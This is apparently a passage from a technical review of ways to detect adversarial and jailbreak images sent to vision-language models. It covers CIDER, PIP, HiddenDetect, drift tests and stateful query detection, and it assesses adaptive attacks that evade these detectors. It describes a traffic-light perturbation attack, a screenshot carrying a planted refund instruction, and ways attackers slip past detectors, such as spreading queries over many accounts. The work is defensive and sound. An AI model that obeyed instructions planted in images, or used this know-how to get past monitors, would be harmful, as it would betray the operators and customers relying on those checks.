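Xu and colleagues' own detector, CIDER, compares the image with the user's request instead of the response. They found that images altered for jailbreaking were nearly always closer to a harmful request than clean images were. But similarity varied so much from one request to another that no single threshold separated the two groups. CIDER therefore compares each image with a cleaned-up copy of itself. A denoiser, a neural network that removes noise step by step, produces seven progressively cleaner copies, and CIDER computes

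Δ = cos(request, original image) − cos(request, denoised image)

for each. Denoising removes part of the perturbation, so Δ should be large for an altered image and close to zero for a clean one. CIDER flags the image if Δ exceeds a threshold for any of the seven.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass. CIDER detected 80% of 800 pairs of an adversarial image and a harmful request, and 94% of the pairs from a second attack method. It added only about a second per image.

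The implied false-positive rate of 5% looks too low for normal use. CIDER refuses to answer when it flags an image, and it reduced the models' scores by about 30% on a benchmark of ordinary questions. Refusing 5% of the questions could not lower the scores that much. One probable reason is that Xu and colleagues set the threshold using clean images paired with harmful requests, while real customers mostly ask harmless questions. An operator should set the threshold using ordinary exchanges from the log.

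CIDER would also be a poor fit for the traffic-light attack. The question "should I stop or go?" is harmless, and the attacker didn't need to move the image closer to it. An operator could try comparing the image with the stored response instead of the request. If the image resembles "the light is green" only because of a perturbation, that similarity should fall after denoising. Xu and colleagues didn't test this variation. They designed CIDER for faint perturbations, and a denoiser that preserves the picture's visible content will also preserve any instructions written in it.

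### Signals inside the model

An operator who runs the model can also examine the computation between the image and the response. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask the model an irrelevant question about each image, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignore the answer. They record how much attention each layer gives to each image token when the model produces its first word. For a version of InstructBLIP with 32 layers and 32 image tokens, this gives 1,024 numbers. A simple classifier, trained on 5,000 clean images and attacked copies of them, then uses these numbers to separate clean images from attacked ones.

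On everyday photographs from the COCO collection, PIP caught 96.5% of images with perturbations aimed at the model's output and flagged 1% of clean ones. It caught all images with perturbations aimed at the vision encoder, but the reported false-positive rate was 10%. Unfamiliar clean images are a more likely cause of the extra false alarms than the explanation Zhang and colleagues give, which is that the classifier had never seen this kind of attack. A false-positive rate depends on clean images, so it should not change with the attack. The classifier had learned from COCO images, and on ImageNet photographs its false-positive rate was 10% for both kinds of attack. An operator should therefore train the classifier on the service's own traffic.

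Asking three irrelevant questions and flagging an image only if all three raised an alarm reduced the false-alarm rate on ImageNet images to about 6%, while still catching at least 90% of attacks. PIP caught 96.5% of attacked images when each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255, but only 38% when the changes were fainter, with a limit of 2.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of refusal in the language model's hidden states. It uses a list of words associated with refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, it converts the hidden state at the last input token into scores for every word in the vocabulary, then measures how closely those scores match the list. It uses a small set of safe and unsafe examples to find the layers that respond most strongly to unsafe requests. In a version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, these were layers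 16 to 29. The final score is the sum of the matches across those layers.

On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's score had an AUC of 99.7% on a mixed set of harmful image-and-text requests and 84.6% on harmful instructions written inside images. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard had AUCs of 85% to 86% on the first set and 71% to 73% on the second. On Qwen-VL, HiddenDetect's AUCs fell to 91.0% and 76.4%. Jiang and colleagues report no false-positive rates.

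The clean examples used to test HiddenDetect were ordinary questions, so a detector that only recognised harmful subjects would also have done well. The results support using HiddenDetect to find harmful requests, including those written in an image, but provide little evidence about other kinds of manipulation. An instruction to approve a refund isn't inherently harmful and may produce no refusal signal. The score is more useful alongside the stored response, since a strong refusal signal followed by a cooperative answer suggests that something overrode the model's safety training.

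*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports even higher figures for a later detector, with an AUC of at least 99.97% on LLaVA for each of five attacks. An adapted version of an older method, GradSafe, averaged 73% on the same attacks but ranged from 6% to 100%. At 6%, it nearly always ranked attacked inputs as safer than clean ones. An average can hide such a failure, so an operator should ask for results on each attack. When scores are near perfect, the operator should also check that the clean and attacked test inputs don't differ in some obvious way, such as their subject.

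### What each check needs from the log

An investigator can run all six checks after the event if the log holds the right data and the necessary models are still available.

| Check | Data from the log | Models and software |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of image and response | Pooled embedding and response | The matching text encoder |
| MirrorCheck | Pooled embedding and a descriptive response | An image generator and the encoder that produced the embedding |
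| CIDER | Image and request | A denoiser, an image encoder and a text encoder |
| JailGuard | Image, prompts and sampling settings | The deployed model |
| PIP | Image | The deployed model, with access to its attention values, and a trained classifier |
| HiddenDetect | Image and prompts | The deployed model, with access to its hidden states |

The basic version of MirrorCheck uses the image only to compute an embedding, so a stored embedding works equally well. The version that adds noise to the encoders has to embed the image again.

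Under the example schedule, the shop keeps responses for 30 days and most images for only three. An investigator who hears about an attack on day 20 could still run the first two checks on any exchange, but could run the other four only on sessions whose images the shop had kept. Computing some of the scores when the image arrives avoids this limit. CIDER's result is seven numbers. HiddenDetect's is one number per layer, calculated from hidden states the model has already computed for its answer. PIP's 1,024 attention values would take about 2 kB, but collecting them requires asking the model an extra question for every image.

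Customers of a closed API can run the first three checks on their own machines, using a separate encoder. They can also run JailGuard by paying for several more queries per image, but if they replay an image later, the queries may go to a newer model that no longer makes the original mistake. Only the provider can run PIP and HiddenDetect, unless it gives customers access to the model's internal values.

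## Watching traffic over time: drift tests and related queries

Outlier scores and response checks assess each exchange separately, so they can't show whether a service's traffic has changed as a whole or whether one customer is sending many slightly different copies of the same picture. Either can be a sign of an attack even if no single image looks suspicious. An operator can look for both using the pooled embeddings, timestamps and account IDs already in the log.

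### Comparing recent images with older ones

A drift test compares two sets of embeddings, such as last week's and the reference set, and estimates how likely it is that they differ only by chance. Three kinds are common.

**Distance between means** is the simplest test. The operator computes the mean of each set and measures the distance between them. This needs very little computation, but it misses any change that leaves the mean the same. For example, if half of the attack images shift the embedding three units one way and the other half shift it three units the opposite way, the mean doesn't move.

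**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares pairs of images instead. It uses a similarity function k, often the same Gaussian hill as in a kernel density estimate, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ are two different older images, and y and y′ two different recent ones, then

MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the older images, 0.62 among the recent ones and 0.55 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. With a Gaussian k, MMD can detect any difference between the two distributions, given enough images. With the ordinary dot product as k, the formula gives only the squared distance between the means.

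To check whether 0.12 is unusually large, the operator can mix the two sets, then randomly split the images and recompute MMD² perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give 0.12 or more, chance would produce such a result about 0.3% of the time. Comparing 10,000 older images with 10,000 recent ones takes about 200 million similarity calculations, but the software can store the results and reuse them for every split.

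**A classifier** can also serve as a drift test. The operator trains it on half of the images to tell recent embeddings from older ones, then tests it on the other half. If the traffic hasn't changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test images the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be good evidence of a change. The classifier also ranks the recent images by how different they look from the older ones, which gives an investigator a place to start.

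The results of all three tests depend on the period they cover. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, used MMD to look for a leak in a water network. When they compared one day with the next, the test detected weekends, but with one-week periods it mainly detected the leak. An online shop may also receive different pictures at weekends, so whole weeks are a sensible starting point. Hinder and colleagues also prove that common drift tests that compare two periods miss some changes.

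### Why rare attacks vanish in the average

Suppose an attack shifts an image's embedding by three standard deviations in one direction, and the operator knows which direction to watch. If a share p of the images are attack images, the mean moves by 3p standard deviations. The mean of n clean images also varies by chance, with a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations. The signal, measured in standard errors, is therefore

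3p ÷ (1/√n) = 3p√n

For a signal of three standard errors, n has to be 1/p².

| Share of attack images | Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 1,000,000 |

When attacks are a hundred times rarer, the operator needs ten thousand times as many images. The shop with a million images a day could collect the number in the last row within a day, but a test on that many images also detects tiny harmless changes. If 1% of the images come from a new version of the phone app that shifts embeddings by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction, the mean moves by 0.003 standard deviations. The attack moves it by exactly the same amount, so collecting more images doesn't help to tell the two apart.

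The table also understates how many images are needed, because an operator rarely knows the direction in advance. If the embeddings vary equally and independently in 768 directions, the distance between means includes chance variation from all of them. The operator would then need about 13 times as many images, or 1,300 at a share of 10% and 13 million at 0.1%.

The other two tests have the same problem. MMD² is proportional to the square of the attack share, so it is 10,000 times smaller at 0.1% than at 10%. A classifier that recognised every attack image could reach 55% accuracy at a 10% share, but only 50.05% at 0.1%.

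Counting extreme images works better than averaging all of them. If clean embeddings followed a normal distribution, only 0.135% of them would lie more than three standard deviations out in the chosen direction, compared with half of the attack images. If attack images made up 0.1% of traffic, the count would give a signal of three standard errors after about 49,000 images, while the average would need a million. Real embeddings have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the advantage would be smaller. The daily share of images above a fixed outlier score is still worth tracking.

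### Grouping images by account or source

Attack images that are rare in the whole stream may be common in one part of it. Suppose the shop receives a million images in a day, including 1,000 attack images, and the attack images come from five accounts that each send 200 of them and 50 ordinary images. Attack images make up 80% of what each account sends, so the account's mean shifts by 2.4 standard deviations. The standard error for 250 images is about 0.06 standard deviations, so the shift is about 38 standard errors. Even an account that sends only five images, three of them attack images, would show a shift of about four standard errors.

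A customer who only asks about lamps has an unusual average without doing anything wrong, so the operator should compare an account's new images with its past ones or with a reference set of similar images. An operator who tests hundreds of thousands of accounts also needs a threshold well above three standard errors, because many accounts will exceed three by chance.

Grouping by account fails if the account holders are the victims. A manipulated picture on a popular web page may reach thousands of customers' automated assistants, but each account's log will contain only one copy. Grouping by the source website recorded with each image brings the copies together. Grouping by upload route and app version is also useful. If a shift appears in only one app version, a software change is a more likely cause than an attack.

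### The Los Alamos test for image and text embeddings

Drift tests can also use the relation between images and text. In *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and BLIP, two similar models that can classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of category names. They suggest that an attack only has to push an image into the wrong category and doesn't have to place it near that category's ordinary images, so attack images should form looser clusters than clean ones.

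To measure looseness, the test calculates the shortest total length of line that would connect all the embeddings in one network. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a ruler, that length is 2. Moving the last point to 5 increases it to 5. This length is the simplest part of total persistence, a quantity from topology (the mathematics of shape) that also accounts for loops and holes. The test has four steps.

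1. It adds the images under examination to a large set of clean ones and computes the total persistence of their embeddings.
2. It does the same for the embeddings of the category names, and takes the difference between the two results.
3. For each image, it calculates how much this difference would change if the image's embedding moved slightly.
4. It includes these values in the similarity function k and runs an MMD test.

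In 58 of 65 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack, the difference in step 2 rose steadily as Vu and colleagues replaced clean images with attacked ones. A second topological measure rose in some set-ups and fell in others, so an operator would need example attacks to know which direction to expect.

The published test needs a batch of images, and Vu and colleagues used batches of 50 to 100, plus 1,000 or 3,000 additional clean images for the first step. They set the false-positive rate at 5% per batch and ran each test 100 times. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, both the new test and the existing MMD test on which it builds detected nearly every attacked batch for many types of attack. Against one standard attack, the reported improvement over the MMD test ranged from zero to 16.7%, with no improvement where both tests detected every batch. Because each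 test was run 100 times, gains in percentage points would be whole numbers. The reported gains are therefore probably relative, and the smallest nonzero gain, 1.5%, could be a single extra batch.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New approach detects adversarial attacks in multimodal AI systems* (2025) makes broader claims than the experiments support. It says the method identifies threats whether they originate in text, images or both, and is consistently and significantly better than existing defences. The experiments altered only the images, and some of the improvements were slight.

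The main difficulty for an operator is that each test batch contained either only clean images or only attacked ones. If 0.1% of the shop's images are attack images, a random batch of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing any. The test is therefore better suited to images that are already grouped, such as those from one account or one website. It also needs a fixed list of texts. The shop could use its product categories, but a general-purpose assistant has no obvious equivalent.

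The values from step 3 might also work as a score for single images. Vu and colleagues calculated them for each of 500 images and found that clean and attacked images had visibly different distributions, but they don't report error rates for such a score. Bhattarai, Vu and Zollicoffer (2025) released the code as open source under the paper's title, so an operator could test this.

### Drift monitoring in practice

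Companies already use drift tests widely, mostly for reasons unrelated to attacks. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They explain that operators often can't get the correct answer for each input while a system is running, so they track changes in the inputs and outputs as a substitute for measuring accuracy. They found that tools for monitoring drift and performance were more mature than those for monitoring qualities such as fairness.

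There is much less evidence about how well such monitoring works. A second review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), examined 94 sources, of which 78 presented an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live production. The evidence was particularly thin for generative AI, where it came mostly from vendors and other non-academic sources. These counts cover monitoring of every kind, so they don't show how well comparing embeddings works. But they are a good reason to test a commercial drift alarm on the service's own traffic, mixed with a known number of attack images, before relying on it.

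The 2026 review also found that tools detect problems largely automatically, but people still do much of the investigation. None of the sources covered a whole system from incoming data to final application, which makes causes hard to trace. An investigator should therefore check the system's change history, including updates to the resizing software, before looking for an attacker.

### Near-copies from the same account

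An attacker who has no copy of the model may have to work by trial and error, sending an image, looking at the answer, and sending a slightly altered version. This can take thousands of queries, each closely resembling earlier ones. Stateful detection compares every new image with the same account's previous images and flags any that are too similar, unlike an outlier score, which flags images that are too far from other people's.

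Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the original design for image classifiers.

1. An encoder turns each image into a short vector. Its training gives slightly rotated or shifted copies of a picture nearly the same vector.
2. The detector stores each account's vectors for a limited time or a limited number of queries.
3. For each new image, it computes the mean distance to the k nearest vectors from the same account.
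4. If this distance is below a threshold, it flags the image and clears the account's history. The operator can close the account at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't easily tell what triggered the alarm.

They chose vectors over stored images partly because a small rotation can greatly change the pixel-by-pixel distance between two pictures. Vectors also save storage and protect users' privacy. The shop's log already contains suitable vectors, and comparing them takes little computation, with fewer than a million multiplications for an account with 1,000 earlier images and 768 numbers per embedding.

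The value of k determines how many similar pictures a customer can send before the alarm goes off. Suppose k is 10 and a customer has sent five almost identical photographs of a shoe, each 0.05 from the next one they send. If the other five of the ten nearest images are 0.6 away, the mean distance is about 0.33. If an attacker has sent fifty near-copies at the same distance of 0.05, the mean is 0.05. A larger k allows more retakes but delays the alarm. The delay matters for adversarial patches, because OWASP estimates that an attacker needs only tens of queries for them.

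Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they were sent in random order, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. Real customers also send related pictures, which are more likely to cause false alarms than a random sequence of unrelated photographs. The shop's order pages all share a layout, so their embeddings will be close together even when no one is experimenting. Screenshots therefore need their own threshold, based on the histories of ordinary accounts.

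The deployed model's own encoder may be a poor choice for this comparison, because an attack like the one on ImageBind could make two identical-looking pictures appear unrelated in the log. A separate encoder that the attack doesn't affect is more likely to give them similar embeddings.

The stored history also has to cover the whole search. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries at one a minute would take about seven days. A rate limit would make an attack take longer, so a one-day history could miss most of it. The shop keeps its pooled embeddings for 90 days, which would be more than enough.

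### Later versions

*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the original design for working only on small datasets and for clearing the history after every detection. In its CIFAR-10 tests, that design flagged only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. Blacklight replaces the encoder with many short hashes of parts of the image, and compares them with a database of all users' queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences of this kind have reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. That figure is a best case and applies to attacks that depend on sending similar queries.

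Some harmless traffic also contains many similar images. For example, almost all the images from a fixed security camera are alike. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore added a second step that examines how the classifier's scores change from one image to the next within a group of similar images. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, so the scores should be related over time. OWASP similarly notes that the model's confidence generally rises during such a search.

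The detector found attack sequences with a true-positive rate of up to 100% and a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for a leading earlier method. Lee and colleagues assume that the scores of clean camera frames are independent over time. This won't always be true, because a car driving towards the camera could steadily raise the score for "car". Even a 6% false-positive rate would produce too many false alarms for a service that checks thousands of accounts.

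These evaluations used image classifiers, which give a score for each label. For a vision-language model, an operator could track the scores of particular words instead. If an account sends forty near-copies of a traffic-light photograph and the score for "go" gradually catches up with the score for "stop", the sequence is much more suspicious than it would be from the similarity alone. This requires logging the top token scores.

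### What stateful detection cannot see

An attacker can prepare an image on another model, or on their own copy of the operator's, and send the operator only the finished version. The account's history then contains no series of trial queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their method can't detect such attacks by definition, and recommend combining it with a defence designed for these attacks. The risk is greatest for services built on open models, because anyone can download the same encoder. The operator has to rely on outlier scores and response checks to catch these images.

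Text-in-image attacks may also need little searching. OWASP notes that attackers can often use standard inputs already known to work, and that query limits don't affect attacks that need only one try. The order-page screenshot with the planted refund instruction could succeed the first time anyone sends it.

Per-account histories also miss a search that someone spreads over many accounts, because no single history contains enough near-copies. The original design only makes this more expensive, on the assumption that each account requires something like a valid credit card or phone number. OWASP recommends identity checks and similar hurdles for new accounts. For services without reliable accounts, it suggests grouping queries by network address or device.

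The operator can also compare each image with those from all accounts, as Blacklight does. At a million images a day, 90 days of embeddings add up to 90 million vectors, and searching them usually requires an index that finds approximate neighbours. Comparing across accounts also produces a new kind of false alarm, because hundreds of customers may upload the same product photograph from the shop's website. The shop can exclude exact or nearly exact copies of pictures it published, but not looser matches, because an attacker may start from one of those pictures too. For the remaining matches, the time between queries, the network addresses and the age of the accounts can help an investigator decide whether the senders are connected.

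## How reliably embedding scores catch adversarial images

An attacker who sends only a finished image leaves no trail of near-copies, so the operator has to recognise that single image. Published AUCs for embedding scores on this task range from about 32%, which is worse than guessing, to 100%. Much of this spread comes from how demanding the tests were, which depends on what part of the model the attack targeted, whether the developers had trained the detector on the same attack, and whether the attacker had planned for the detector.

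### Perturbations aimed at the image embedding

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect's four outlier scores on two versions of CLIP and on two fused models, ALBEF and TCL. The models classified photographs from five collections and matched photographs from two others with captions. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

The table gives the results on ImageNet, the most varied of the five classification datasets and so probably the closest to the images a general-purpose service receives. Each cell shows the AUC, then the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacked images. The CLIP model is the ResNet-50 version.

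| Score | CLIP, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.7% / 1.6% | 98.6% / 7.2% | 51.9% / 93.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6% / 9.3% | 99.9% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 64.8% |
| Kernel density | 98.7% / 7.2% | 96.8% / 16.9% | 66.8% / 81.8% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.3% / 1.9% | 91.9% / 29.4% | 78.8% / 67.7% |
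| Maximum concept matching | 86.1% / 60.4% | 92.2% / 25.4% | 63.0% / 97.6% |

With CLIP, the nearest-neighbour score caught 95% of the attacks and flagged 1.6% of clean images, or about 16,000 in a million. No score came first on both models, so an operator can't rely on published results to choose one without testing it on the encoder in use. In the classification tests, altering the caption as well as the image changed the AUCs of the four GeoDetect scores by at most two points.

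On the other four collections, every GeoDetect score exceeded 99% with CLIP, and on CIFAR-10 all four scores reached 100%. Adversarial images may be easier to detect in those collections than in real traffic. CIFAR-10's photographs are only 32 pixels wide and have little fine detail when enlarged for CLIP, so a faint perturbation could stand out more than it would in a sharp photograph.

Some of the perfect figures also come from small test sets. On Flickr30k, one of the two caption collections, CLIP's nearest-neighbour score had a false-positive rate of 0% against attacks on the image embedding. The reported rates for that collection go up in steps of about half a percentage point, which implies roughly 200 clean test images. If a detector flags none of 200 clean images, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of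 images). At that rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day would get 15,000 false alerts a day.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues left Mahalanobis distance and kernel density out of the caption tests because the caption collections have no category labels, yet the formulas they give for these scores don't use labels. If the classification tests in fact used a separate mean for each category, the table's figures for these scores don't apply to an operator who has only unlabelled traffic.

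### When the attack has another target

The last column of the table is more useful for most operators. It shows results for attacks on ALBEF's joint embedding of image and text instead of the image's own embedding. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score was hardly better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance did better, with an AUC of 81% on ImageNet and at least 99% on the other four collections. This fits the earlier geometric argument that Mahalanobis distance detects displacements in directions where clean images hardly vary, even when ordinary distance doesn't increase.

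Detection was even worse for TCL. When TCL matched images with captions, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 33% on Flickr30k and 34% on COCO against attacks on the joint embedding, which means altered images tended to lie closer to the reference images than clean ones did. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the original score reached 96% and 98% against attacks on TCL's image embedding, and the operator doesn't know in advance which embedding an attacker will target.

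Attacks like NVIDIA's on the traffic light also have a target beyond the image embedding. The near-perfect results therefore apply least well to these attacks, which are the ones operators of text-generating models have most reason to worry about.

### Training a detector on the attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector, the small neural network that combines 43 measurements of how an image matches 70 general prompts. They used three collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet), three CLIP-style encoders and five standard attacks. For each of the 45 combinations, they trained a new detector on clean images and attacked copies, then tested it on other images altered by the same attack. The AUC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95%.

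For one combination, they also report how many attacks the detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, with a CLIP model called ViT-B/16 and an attack called PGD, it caught 92.85% of attacked images while flagging 5% of clean ones. They then removed some of the measurements and trained the detector again:

| Measurements used | AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
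| All 43 | 98.7% | 92.85% |
| Without the two that need altered copies of the image | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| Only those that describe the seven groups of prompts | 94.7% | 74.1% |

An operator who deleted the image and kept only the embedding would miss about 13% of these attacks instead of 7% (middle row). This difference is hard to see in the AUC, which falls by only 1.5 percentage points. From the first row to the last, the AUC falls by four points, while the share of attacks caught falls by nearly nineteen.

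### Attacks the detector was not trained on

An operator won't usually have examples of the next attack. To simulate this situation, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector on PGD alone and tested it on the other four attacks. The averages below cover all nine combinations of dataset and encoder.

| Attack | Average AUC, trained on this attack | Average AUC, trained on PGD | Lowest AUC, trained on PGD |
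|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| CW | 98.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| Flow | 99.6% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

The detector trained on PGD also worked well on the other attacks, but some of them are more similar to PGD than others. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, note that two of AutoAttack's four components are variants of PGD, so a detector trained on PGD should do well on it. Results fell the most on Flow, the only spatial attack in the group. A clean image scored higher than a Flow-attacked one in 0.4% of pairs when the detector was trained on Flow, and in 7.2% when it was trained on PGD.

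Differences of about one percentage point in these results mean little. For example, on Tiny-ImageNet with the ViT-B/32 encoder, the detector trained on PGD did better against AutoAttack (92.2%) than the one trained on AutoAttack (91.0%). The test also varied only the attack, keeping the same encoder and photograph collection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report how many images from unfamiliar attacks the detector caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

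Nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density don't use examples of attacks, except when the operator sets the threshold with them. This is an advantage against new attacks, but the scores still became less reliable when attacks targeted the joint embedding instead of the image embedding.

### The model's own confidence

Flagging images that the model classifies with low confidence would require fewer resources. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried this on the same 45 combinations, using the highest probability that the model assigned to any category. The AUC ranged from 58.3% to 99.98%. For the same attack (CW) and encoder (ViT-B/16), it was 70% on CIFAR-10, 63% on STL-10 and nearly 100% on Tiny-ImageNet.

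On Tiny-ImageNet, confidence alone beat the 43-measurement detector in six of the 15 combinations, once by almost eight percentage points. Operators should therefore always include confidence as a baseline, but it is too erratic to rely on because some attacks make the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Maximum concept matching, which is essentially the same calculation, varied even more in tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, from 34% to 97%.

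### Attackers who plan for the detector

All the results so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Researchers have repeatedly found that detectors with excellent results on such attacks fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade them.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector with the four embedding scores on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using a separate adaptive attack for each detector. The four scores had average AUCs between 65% and 75%. Their detector averaged 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10, compared with at least 97% on both datasets in tests with ordinary attacks and a similar encoder.

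A detector with an AUC of 70% makes a poor alarm. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 18% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. A detector with an AUC of 84% would catch about 41%. The assumption seems reasonable here because, for the AUC of 98.7% in the earlier test, it predicts a detection rate of 93%, almost exactly what Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured.

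Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, namely that GeoDetect "remains robust" under adaptive attacks. Their own table supports this only in part.

| | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Vashagh and Razavi-Far |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching photographs with captions | Classifying small photographs |
| Models | Two versions of CLIP, ALBEF and TCL | One version of CLIP |
| Scores tested | Nearest neighbours and local intrinsic dimensionality | All four, and response profiles |
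| AUC, nearest neighbours | 50% to 74% | 63% to 78% |
| AUC, local intrinsic dimensionality | 32% to 95% | 62% to 68% |

Using a nearest-neighbour score with CLIP, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured AUCs of 99.5% or more against ordinary attacks, but only 60% to 74% against adaptive ones. With ALBEF and TCL, the score was no better than guessing on Flickr30k. An operator who relies on the distance between pooled embeddings should assume that an informed attacker can evade detection.

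The claim of robustness therefore depends on local intrinsic dimensionality. On COCO, its AUC stayed between 84% and 95% for all four models. On Flickr30k, with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, it fell to 52% for one attack and 32% for another. The version of the score used in these tests also combines vectors from several layers of the model, which most logs won't contain.

Even the good COCO results may overstate how well the detector works. In three cases, the adaptive attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one. For attacks on ALBEF's joint embedding, for example, the AUC rose from 80% to 92%. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the ordinary attack, so the lower AUC is the relevant one. The increase also suggests that the adaptive attack was far from the strongest possible, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used smaller reference batches for ALBEF and TCL in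 this test, which may explain part of the increase.

The simulated attacker knew which score the operator used but not which clean images were used for comparison. This is realistic if the operator keeps the reference set secret. The result is evidence that this kind of attacker still leaves a detectable trace on COCO, but not that attackers in general do.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also give no results for the four embedding scores against ordinary attacks in the same set-up, so we can't tell how much of the poor performance is due to the attacker's knowledge. They used a separate attack on each detector, and a network that combines 43 measurements is harder to attack than a single distance, so the new detector's lead of about ten percentage points may partly reflect a less effective attack. The AUC also doesn't measure how many of the altered images still fooled the model, and missing an image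 does less harm if evading the detector makes the attack fail at its original purpose.

*TTP*, a 2026 paper presenting a defence for CLIP-style models, says that existing defences applied at the time of use do not reliably distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones. This assessment may be biased because the paper offers a replacement, but the adaptive results above also suggest that it is right.

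### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that withstands every attack up to a given size could be used to build a classifier that resists attacks up to half that size. Building robust classifiers has proved very difficult and remains an unsolved problem, which is a reason to doubt claims that a detector withstands every attack.

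Suppose a classifier and a detector together accept clean images and label them correctly, and either flag or correctly label any image altered by up to 8 units. Someone then submits an image altered by up to 4 units.

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, return the classifier's label.
2. If it flags the image, search all the images within 4 units for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

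The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within 4 units of the altered image and the detector accepts it. The image the search finds is also within 4 units of the altered image, so it is at most 8 units from the original. Any image that the detector accepts at that distance has the correct label, so the new classifier is right for every alteration of up to 4 units. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

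This classifier is impractical because it has to search far too many images. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. A claim to have built a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier, even a very slow one, therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have built the classifier itself.

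He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best known. One was reported to handle 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a certain distance, while the best classifier managed 30% at half that distance. The 12 included the detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance, both proposed in 2018 papers. The claims were inflated mainly because most developers had tested their detectors on a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

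An operator can apply the same check to a new detector. Tramèr adds the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and treats the total as an upper limit on the errors. The response-profile detector has a false-positive rate of 5% and misses 7.15% of attacks. Assuming the encoder misclassifies 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images, at least 78% of images would be safe against changes of about 10 out of 255. A claim that this held for all attacks would imply a classifier with 78% accuracy against changes of about 5 out of 255. The best comparable classifier that Tramèr cites had 79% accuracy against changes of 4 out of 255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far make no such claim, and the lower AUCs in their adaptive test suggest it would be false.

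Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* that their detector, which is based on CLIP phrases, needs no attack examples and works regardless of the attack method, classifier or dataset. Such a detector would be very useful to customers of a closed API. This broad claim could mean that the detector works on many known attacks, or that it works on any attack within a given distance of the original image. The second is much harder to achieve, and only strong adaptive tests could support it.

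The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, and several questions remain open:

- Extra computation might make robust classifiers easier to build after all. Tramèr knows of no way to exploit it, but has no proof that none exists.
- His comparisons date from 2021 and use classifiers trained on small datasets. CLIP learned from far more images, so a shortage of data may be less of an obstacle for a detector built on it.
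- The proof doesn't cover patches, because it needs distances that add up. One small patch in the top left corner can turn image A into B, and another in the bottom right can turn B into C, but a single patch that turns A into C would have to cover nearly the whole picture.
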